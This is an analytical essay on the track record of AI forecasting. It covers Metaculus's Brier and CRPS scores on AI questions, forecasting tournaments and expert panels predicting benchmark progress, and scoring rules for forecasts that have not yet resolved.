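Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (24 March 2023) that the community's Brier score was 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". He called the AI forecasts close to random because 0.237 is close to 0.25, the score from always predicting 50%. He also noted that the weighted prediction had scored 0.168 in the same category, and that other categories contained AI questions.

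The same day, Guy Raveh made a broader claim in the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), writing that the platform's forecasts of AGI were no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi asked which kind of chance he meant, because a uniform forecast over all future years seemed obviously worse. Raveh answered that he meant flipping a coin to decide which of two periods AGI would arrive in, and that he couldn't think of any default distribution. Scoring couldn't settle his claim, because AGI as Metaculus defined it hadn't arrived. The argument that followed was about Grilo's much narrower claim.

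Metaculus replied on 30 May 2023 in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, saying that the 0.237 score came from a small subset of its AI questions and that the score for all of them was 0.207.

"Small" is an exaggeration. In a second analysis that April, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Grilo (2023) counted 46 resolved questions in the disputed category and 64 across all the AI categories. The community scored 0.234 on the 46 and 0.210 on all 64, so it must have scored about 0.15 on the other 18. A gap that size between groups of 46 and 18 questions could easily be luck. The two sides mostly disagreed about how to describe the same record.

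### The scores

Metaculus graded 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones, averaging each score over the time the question was open. It scored the continuous questions with CRPS, after rescaling every range to run from 0 to 1. The baselines are 50% for yes-or-no questions and a uniform distribution for continuous ones. The skill scores are calculated from Metaculus's figures.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 questions | Skill |
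|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 17% | **0.096** | **44%** |
| Weighted prediction | **0.182** | **27%** | 0.103 | 40% |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0% | 0.172 | 0% |

The yes-or-no questions are a small sample because they had only 64 outcomes, even though more than 2,000 people made over 10,000 forecasts on them.

Metaculus concluded that its forecasters had done considerably better on continuous questions. The raw scores exaggerate how much better, because many of the cut-offs that enter a CRPS are easy to forecast, such as whether a company's value will pass an implausibly high figure. Even the uniform baseline scores 0.172.

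Metaculus was grading its own forecasts, and a reader who pointed out the conflict of interest asked for the data and analysis. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the three authors, referred the reader to the site's public data interface and offered to share his code. Grilo provided some outside confirmation of the community's scores when he recalculated the disputed 0.237 from forecasts he had downloaded and got 0.230. The weighted prediction's score is less certain. It was 0.160 for 64 AI questions on Metaculus's own track record page in April, and Metaculus reported 0.182 in May. The two selections of categories were slightly different, but nobody seems to have explained the difference in scores.

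### A harder baseline for the yes-or-no questions

Forecasting 50% on every question ignores how often AI questions resolve "yes", which Grilo put at 36.5% of the time in the disputed category. Forecasting 36.5% every time would have scored $0.365\times0.635$, or 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. "Close to random" was therefore a fair description of performance on those questions, at least for the community prediction.

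Grilo's April analysis avoided hindsight by applying Laplace's rule of succession to each question, using only questions in the same categories that had already resolved when that question was published. This running base rate scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, so knowing the past share of "yes" answers barely helped.

| Baseline | Its Brier score | Community's skill | Weighted prediction's skill |
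|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 17% | 27% |
| Running base rate | 0.248 | 17% | 27% |
| Share of "yes", known in hindsight | 0.232 | 11% | 22% |

(The skill figures use Metaculus's scores for all 64 questions, and the last row assumes that the 36.5% holds for them too.)

The better support for the sceptics is in how the score changes with distance. In reply to a reader's question, Grilo gave the scores at different times before resolution:

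| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Weighted, AI | Community, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

A year ahead, the community did slightly worse on AI than someone who always said 50%. The gap between its score of 0.254 and the weighted prediction's 0.107 is surprisingly large for two summaries of the same people's forecasts, but that row has 13 questions, too few to support a strong conclusion. Each row also covers a different set of questions, because a question open for three months has no score from a year before. That is presumably why the weighted prediction appears to get better with distance.

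### Could a perfectly calibrated crowd have scored 0.207?

Metaculus supported its reply with a simulation. It assumed that each of the 64 events had exactly the probability the community had given it on average, drew random outcomes many times, and scored the community on each draw. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the actual score of 0.207. The actual score was therefore no reason to reject perfect calibration, and Metaculus argued that one therefore couldn't call the community near chance.

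The first step is right, but the second doesn't follow. A crowd that forecast 50% on every question would have no skill, yet it would pass this test perfectly, because it would score 0.25 both in every simulated run and in reality.

The test is also too weak to catch many badly calibrated crowds. Suppose a crowd gives every question either 25% or 75%. If it is calibrated, its favoured answer is wrong on 16 of 64 questions on average, its expected score is 0.19, and it scores worse than 0.207 about 23% of the time, much like Metaculus's simulation. If its favoured answer is instead wrong on 24 of 64 questions on average, the crowd is overconfident and its expected score is exactly 0.25. A test of calibration at the usual 5% level would still fail to detect this about 35% of the time. Metaculus's other check, a calibration chart in which about half of the 50% confidence intervals contained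 the ideal line, is also limited by the small number of questions.

Metaculus's simulation doesn't address how often a crowd no better than 50% would score 0.207 or lower by luck. As a rough estimate, the imaginary overconfident crowd would do so about 8% of the time, and would match the weighted prediction's 0.182 only 1% or 2% of the time. The real figures depend on the real forecasts, but on the yes-or-no questions alone, the evidence that the community beat 50% seems suggestive rather than strong.

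### Luck and the continuous questions

Metaculus used a bootstrap for the 88 continuous questions, repeatedly drawing random sets from them, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average CRPS would vary with a different selection. Fewer than 0.1% of the sets gave a score as bad as the uniform baseline's 0.172. This is much better evidence than the simulation, because it compares the forecasts with a separate baseline instead of with themselves.

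Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which AI questions often aren't. If the bootstrap figure was exactly 0.1% and the scores have an average correlation of 0.05, the 88 questions carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the 0.1% becomes about 9%. That may be too pessimistic, since the true figure could be far below 0.1%, and the questions covered subjects as different as funding, legislation and the popularity of research fields. In the simulation, correlation would weaken the case of Metaculus's critics, because it spreads out the possible scores and makes a calibrated crowd more likely to score badly.

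A bigger problem is the rival. If the answers fall evenly across the permitted ranges, a uniform forecast has an average CRPS of 1/6, or 0.167, which is close to the 0.172 that Metaculus found. Suppose the question writers had doubled every range by extending its upper end, and nobody had changed a forecast. The uniform baseline would still score about 0.167, but the community's 0.096 would fall to 0.048, because the same error in years or dollars would be half as large a share of the range. Its skill would rise from 44% to about 71%. (Extending both ends would give the baseline a better score, since the answers would bunch in the middle.)

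So the 44% shows that the community knew roughly where in each range the answer would fall, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Many questions were about series with a known past, such as company values or benchmark scores, and a forecast of no change or a continued trend would probably have beaten the uniform one easily. Metaculus didn't compare its forecasts with either, so the 44% doesn't show whether the community knew more than the latest published figure.

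### Why extra confidence hurt

The weighted prediction won clearly on yes-or-no questions but lost on continuous ones. Under CRPS it lost narrowly, 0.103 to 0.096. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, where higher is better, it lost 0.842 to 0.969. Grilo at first read the logarithmic result as a win for the weighted prediction, because lower is better on the other two scores in the discussion, and Mühlbacher corrected him.

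Mühlbacher's explanation was that the community had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising made the overconfidence worse. The logarithmic score penalises overconfidence much more heavily than CRPS does.

Narrowing a bell-shaped forecast from a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.07 shows the size of the effect. The forecast is centred on the middle of a range from 0 to 1. Both scores are penalties.

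| Answer | Logarithmic, wide | Logarithmic, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the centre | −1.38 | **−1.74** | 0.023 | **0.016** |
| 0.3 from the centre | **3.12** | 7.44 | **0.244** | 0.261 |

Under the logarithmic score, narrowing the forecast improves the score by 0.36 on a perfect hit and worsens it by 4.33 on the miss, so one miss cancels about twelve hits. Under CRPS, one miss cancels between two and three hits. A handful of bad misses among 88 questions could therefore produce the pattern Metaculus found.

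The same adjustment may have corrected a bias in the probability forecasts. Metaculus ran an earlier set of AI questions in 2019 and 2020 for top forecasters and AI safety experts, and the results gave very weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were too cautious.

### AI against other subjects

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most. In Grilo's April figures, the running base rate did equally badly on AI questions and on the site as a whole, and only the forecasters' scores differed. The figures therefore don't support the idea that AI questions are harder because their answers are more evenly split between "yes" and "no".

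| Questions | Running base rate | Community | Skill | Weighted | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.248 | 0.210 | 15% | 0.160 | 35% |
| All subjects | 0.247 | 0.127 | 49% | 0.122 | 51% |

Much of the gap between AI questions and all questions was already present a tenth of the way through a question's life, when the community scored 0.226 on AI and 0.160 overall. AI questions may still be harder in ways that a base rate can't capture. Forecasters can use polls for an election and last month's value for an economic statistic, but they may have nothing comparable for a question about an unreleased model.

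AI also wasn't an extreme case among Metaculus's categories. In Grilo's table, the middle 90% of categories had Brier scores between about 0.04 and 0.30, though his summary gives 0.45 for the upper end. The average category had only 27 resolved questions, so luck accounts for part of that spread.

Grilo also looked for features of questions that went with bad forecasts. Over 1,374 questions on all subjects, the community was less accurate where its forecast had changed a lot, even though updating is supposed to bring a forecast closer to the truth. Some commenters suggested that surprising news both changes forecasts and makes questions hard, which is a likelier explanation than another commenter's view that updating was useless. Grilo found a similar pattern among 33 AI questions, but he tested 17 features and only one passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce.

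### An outside grading of the AI tournament

In July 2023 Javier Prieto, from outside Metaculus, graded a related set of forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress in 2019, and 69 had resolved by then. Prieto analysed the weighted prediction when each question closed and concluded that it "narrowly beats chance", this time meaning a uniform distribution.

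He reported that about 70% of the forecasts did better than a uniform one. Muehlbacher pointed out in a comment that even perfect forecasts often fail this test, so the result is not as weak as it sounds. For example, the true probabilities for the sum of two dice beat a uniform forecast only when the total is between 5 and 9, which happens two thirds of the time.

The other figure was an average logarithmic score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site (a uniform forecast scores zero, and higher is better). The range problem affects this comparison too. If the logarithms are natural, ranges about four times as wide on the other questions would explain the whole difference.

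Prieto's most useful finding was that forecasters erred in different directions on different subjects. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when all 69 questions were combined, so the outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they would if the forecasts were well calibrated.

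This resembles the 2022 survey, in which researchers also expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did. It weakens the idea that forecasters were too cautious about everything related to AI. Muehlbacher asked how likely the same bias was to appear in a new set of benchmark questions. This is the right test, because anyone who splits 69 questions into categories has a good chance of finding one that looks biased. Most of these questions were settled before, or very soon after, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

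### The record since 2023

Metaculus doesn't appear to have published a new score for its AI questions as a group. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the community prediction beat 99.5% of entrants in a large general forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. It also reports that events the community prediction rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. None of these figures is specific to AI, although the page presents the platform's AGI question as one of its most cited.

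*Metaculus introduces new forecast scores new leaderboard* describes a "Baseline score" that is positive whenever a forecast is better than chance, which Metaculus still defines as 50% for a yes-or-no question.

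## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Metaculus users decide which questions to answer and how much effort to spend on them. In a tournament or panel, the organisers fix the questions and deadlines beforehand, ask for probabilities and put the same questions to several groups. This lets them compare AI experts directly with superforecasters or the public. Four studies of this kind have produced results about AI. Most of the forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, although the forecasts for 2025 came fairly close.

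### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at Berkeley, set up a contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He recruited 60 to 70 people through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

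| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If each range had really had a 90% chance of containing the result, and the questions had been independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%.

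Forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. That day, Google published a score of 50.3% for its Minerva model, up from a previous best of about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. But the same forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva was about three years ahead of their expectations, and they would still have underestimated the 2023 score.

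Low pay and restrictive software don't seem to be the main reasons the results surprised Hypermind's forecasters. The average payout was only about $20 per question, so they may not have tried very hard, and the software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have landed inside his 90% range without that limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, whose members could enter any distribution they liked. They still gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

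A reader suggested that a useful baseline might have been how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their introduction. On Lambada, a language test, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but anyone could have looked up those scores in 2021.

Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants, because the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had surprised him and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. None of them had registered forecasts, so he could not check his guess.

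### The second round

In July 2022, soon after Minerva's release, Steinhardt published *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which gave his own probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023. The score on MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the score on MMLU reached 86.4%, the 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, with similar but slightly more optimistic forecasts.

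Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, a month longer, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give 74.2%. He thought they had beaten him on MATH, because their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result.

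Two outcomes are too few to establish anyone's skill, so Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had listed several ways scores on MATH might improve, and most of them contributed, but he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models.

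The contest's rules affected the results too. The paper behind the 69.6% also described a method that would have added about ten points, but the method's training data broke the rules. With it, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high. In August 2023 another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, and readers argued about whether running code was comparable to using a calculator in an exam that forbids them.

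Another problem is that a few people may already know the answer. One participant in both this contest and the tournament described below skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. If such people answer anyway, a contest to predict the best score measures access to unreleased systems as well as foresight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

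From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

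The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to "the achieved outcomes" on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
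| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these numbers are depends on what they mean. For the gold medal, the number is the probability that the event happens by a given date. For a test score, it is most naturally read as a tail probability, the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. Steinhardt's figures fit that reading. The AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a tail probability of 21.4% would put the result in the high eighties. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected 88.9%.

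The other possibility is that each figure is the probability of a range of scores around the result. The figures would then reflect much less badly on the forecasters, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges gives 10% to whichever range comes up.

If they are tail probabilities, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and would average about 50%. For four independent questions, the chance that the figures add up to $s$ or less is

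$$\frac{s^4}{24}\qquad\text{for } s\le 1$$

The superforecasters' figures add up to 0.389 and the experts' to 0.985. If the four outcomes had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time and as badly as the experts about 4% of the time. But they weren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they had moved together completely, there would be only one observation, and these chances would be about 10% and 25%.

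A tail probability is always higher for people who expect higher benchmark scores, whatever happens, so it isn't a proper score, and the table doesn't show that the experts were two or three times as accurate on AI. Someone who had been certain that MATH would reach at least 99% would have given a 100% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, and would still have been wrong. The experts' 24.6% is closer than the superforecasters' 9.7% to the 50% that calibration would produce, so the experts probably did better. Measuring how much better would require the continuous ranked probability score for each group's whole distribution.

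Steinhardt had reached the same ranking in 2023, before the tournament's deadline. Because the 2024 scores were not yet known, he used the latest Metaculus forecast to estimate the probability that they would exceed each group's 95th percentile. If a group's 95th percentile was well placed, that probability should be about 5%.

| Forecasts from 2022 | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, MATH | Same, MMLU |
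|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Tournament AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |

Grading one forecast by another is risky because the second may also be wrong. Here the method seems to have given the right ranking but exaggerated the errors. If the forecasts are judged by their tails, the actual scores fell just within the superforecasters' 95th percentiles.

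The superforecasters' initial forecasts for MATH had been much worse, with a 95th percentile of only 55%. They hadn't allowed for Minerva, which came out at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better at that stage simply because they had heard about Minerva. Keeping up with news in the field is a real advantage of expertise, but it may not help with events further ahead.

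Participants also incorrectly forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes that forecast as already inaccurate before the outcome was final. The forecast must have been too low, because the maximum cost could only rise after that point.

### The other questions in the tournament

The experts' apparent advantage disappeared over all 38 questions combined. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck.

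| Value in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters' on AI but more wrong on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about their own fields rather than better judgement of how fast each would move. Optimists may be more likely to enter a field, which could make AI researchers' published dates too early.

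The sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, near the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th.

Individual forecasters did worse than both the no-change rule and the trend rule. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though the Forecasting Research Institute calls the evidence weak. These results combine all subjects, and the no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks. By June 2023, the best MATH score was already 19 points higher than a year earlier. The rule must have done well enough on other questions to offset such misses,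 so its overall win over individuals isn't good evidence that experts know nothing useful about AI.

The trend rule is harder to judge because its forecast for MATH depends on when one draws the trend line. The trend was almost flat just before Minerva. Just after Minerva, a straight line through the last two annual figures would have given about 94% for June 2023, which is 24 points too high and further off than a forecast of no change.

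### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast a set of AI measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

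The table adds a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value given in the survey. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher scores on two of the benchmarks, and the table uses the values from after that announcement. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that human experts get 1. Cybench tests cybersecurity, OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

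| Measure | Latest value | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's miss | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | **0.03** | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | **7.1** | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | **20** | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | **12.6** | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | **0.7** | 16.7 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | **$14.4bn** | $25.7bn |
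| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.38 | **0.18** |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on six of the seven measures, which is much better than individuals did in the persuasion tournament. But nearly everyone knew that AI scores and revenue were rising, so the no-change forecast was easy to beat. It was more accurate than the median only on public concern, the one measure that barely moved.

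Some of the close results are less impressive than they look. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The median was almost exactly right partly because these errors cancelled. The starting value of 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, whose results are often somewhat lower. OSWorld changed during the year, and Epoch AI later corrected the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

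The respondents' written reasons help explain the large errors. On Cybench, some didn't extend the existing trend and mentioned only how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking abilities. On RE-Bench, a few gave forecasts above 1.82, the highest theoretically possible average score, apparently because they hadn't checked the maximum.

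The error on revenue came partly from the survey's starting figure. The survey used $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and close 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because forecasters underestimated growth, as revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 over the next year.

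Respondents could also give 80% ranges. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the outcome, compared with 58% on revenue and 73% on public concern. The benchmark figure is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but it comes from only five outcomes. The 149 people who gave usable ranges for RE-Bench all faced the same result, so they were largely right or wrong together. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

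The survey also included four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. Three questions prove very little, and they tested respondents' understanding of a company's decisions as much as of AI.

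In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports its own staff's ranks among 413 forecasters. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo's rank depends heavily on timing. He was 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced, and 33 of the 40 people ahead of him overall answered afterwards.

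### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel can give forecasters the same information by questioning them all over the same few weeks, and can repeat the questions as AI changes. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the next year and later decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration, so such a record is badly needed.

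In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

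A reader pointed out that the hard section contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast question is also about the best score by any system, so any of many systems could set the record by luck, and a lower score on a later set of problems can't undo it. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the result doesn't show that AI had made five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

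The second early check comes from a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year for tasks an AI system completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

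This result already exceeded the public's median but not the other two. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Instead, it doubled in less than three weeks, and then needed to grow only another 10% in almost eight months to reach their figure. Any panelist who answered after 8 May could have used the new result, so the median combines forecasts based on different information, as in the AI Digest survey.

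These two examples aren't a fair sample of the panel's forecasts. When experts forecast what a record will be at the end of 2026, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong at any time, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. So a list of forecasts already proved wrong before then will contain only underestimates, even if half of the panel's forecasts turn out to be too high.

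Questions about quantities that can fall as well as rise will provide a better test, because a forecast can turn out too high or too low, and nobody can tell which until the period ends. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies' value per employee would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be at least $21 million.

### One surprise or a steady bias?

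The table leaves out the panel for that reason. The other three studies include 13 questions about AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, and the table counts how often AI did better than the median forecast. It treats the persuasion tournament's figures as tail probabilities and uses only the first year of Steinhardt's contest, since the later years repeat the same benchmarks.

| Study | Questions | AI did better than the median forecast |
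|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, June 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion tournament | 4 | 4 |
| AI Digest survey | 5 | 4 |

If AI were equally likely to land above or below each median and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or more out of 13 would be about 1%. But the questions are not independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in both of the first two studies and language models produced most of the other surprises. If each study counts as one observation, the chance of three underestimates out of three is one in eight. The researchers surveyed in 2022 and the entrants in the Metaculus tournament also underestimated the language models of that period, but their errors add little evidence of a lasting bias because they mostly reflect the same surprise.

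The size of the misses can also mislead. A record score can't fall, so a forecast can be too high only by as much as the gain it predicted. Hypermind's first forecast for MATH was 12.7% when the record was 6.9%, so it could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low. Large misses will nearly always be underestimates, even among forecasters whose medians are too high as often as they are too low.

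Forecasters also overestimated some things. In Steinhardt's contest, they overestimated progress on resisting altered images. In 2025, they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern. If forecasters have a consistent bias, it concerns what the best AI systems can do, and perhaps how much money they earn.

Forecasters' main error seems to be underestimating sudden jumps. Forecasts made shortly before Minerva or o3 were much too low, while those made shortly afterwards were about right or slightly too high. Steinhardt's good forecasts came less than three weeks after Minerva. The pattern has continued in 2026. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast how long METR's 50% time horizon would be in 2026. By early March, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026*, her figure already seemed clearly too conservative. If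 jumps are the main problem, forecasters should give more probability to very high scores rather than simply raise every median.

This also helps explain why the 2025 survey did better. Its horizon was only about a year, compared with two or three for many of the persuasion tournament's questions, but that can't be the whole reason, because Hypermind's forecasters missed badly over ten months. About two thirds of the ranked respondents had seen o3 before they answered, so they didn't have to predict one of the largest jumps. Respondents also had more recent scores to extrapolate from than anyone had for MATH in 2021. They did noticeably worse on Cybench, where some of them ignored the trend.

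The respondents' own optimism probably helped too. A group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 was unlikely to be far too pessimistic about the next year, though it might have been far too optimistic if progress had stalled. However, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, so fast timelines alone don't explain the result. Accuracy over one year also may not tell us whose long-run views to trust. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with entries due by 25 January, and the forecasts can be graded when the year ends. If AI again exceeds most of the median forecasts, and for reasons unrelated to the earlier jumps, the case for a steady bias will be considerably stronger.

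## Judging forecasts of events that have not happened yet

Most forecasts of AGI are unresolved and may remain so for decades, but a grader can already score the part of a forecast distribution that covers years that have passed.

### The penalty so far

Suppose a forecaster gave an event probability $F$ of happening by today, and it hasn't happened. The logarithmic penalty so far is $-\log(1-F)$, the same penalty that *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives for an event that did not occur. A forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.357, and a forecast of 5% receives 0.051.

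The two scores differ by the logarithm of 1.36, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.70. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give the second a weight of 58% and the first 42%. Ten such independent events would bring the ratio to about 21, but AGI is only one event.

Statisticians call a date censored when they know only that it lies beyond some point. If $T$ is the day of grading, the full rule for a forecast distribution is

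$$-\log g(y)\ \text{ if the event happened at } y\le T,\qquad -\log\big(1-F(T)\big)\ \text{ if it has not happened by } T$$

This is the ordinary logarithmic score for a forecast that merges all dates after $T$ into a single outcome, "later", so it is proper. Because it merges those dates, it gives the same score to a person who expects AGI in 2035 and one who expects it never, if both gave the same probability to the years up to $T$.

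The scoring rule stays proper only if the grader picks the grading date without looking at the outcomes and counts every milestone, whether or not it has arrived.

Take Fay, who spread her probability evenly over 10 years, and Gus, who spread his over 40. The milestone keeps failing to arrive:

| Years passed | Fay's penalty | Gus's penalty | Likelihood ratio in favour of Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
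| 5 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 7.75 |

If the milestone then arrives halfway through the tenth year, Fay wins. She gave that date a probability density of 0.1 per year and Gus gave it 0.025, so the final ratio is 4 to 1 in her favour. An interim score fairly summarises the evidence to date, but a forecaster who is well ahead can still lose.

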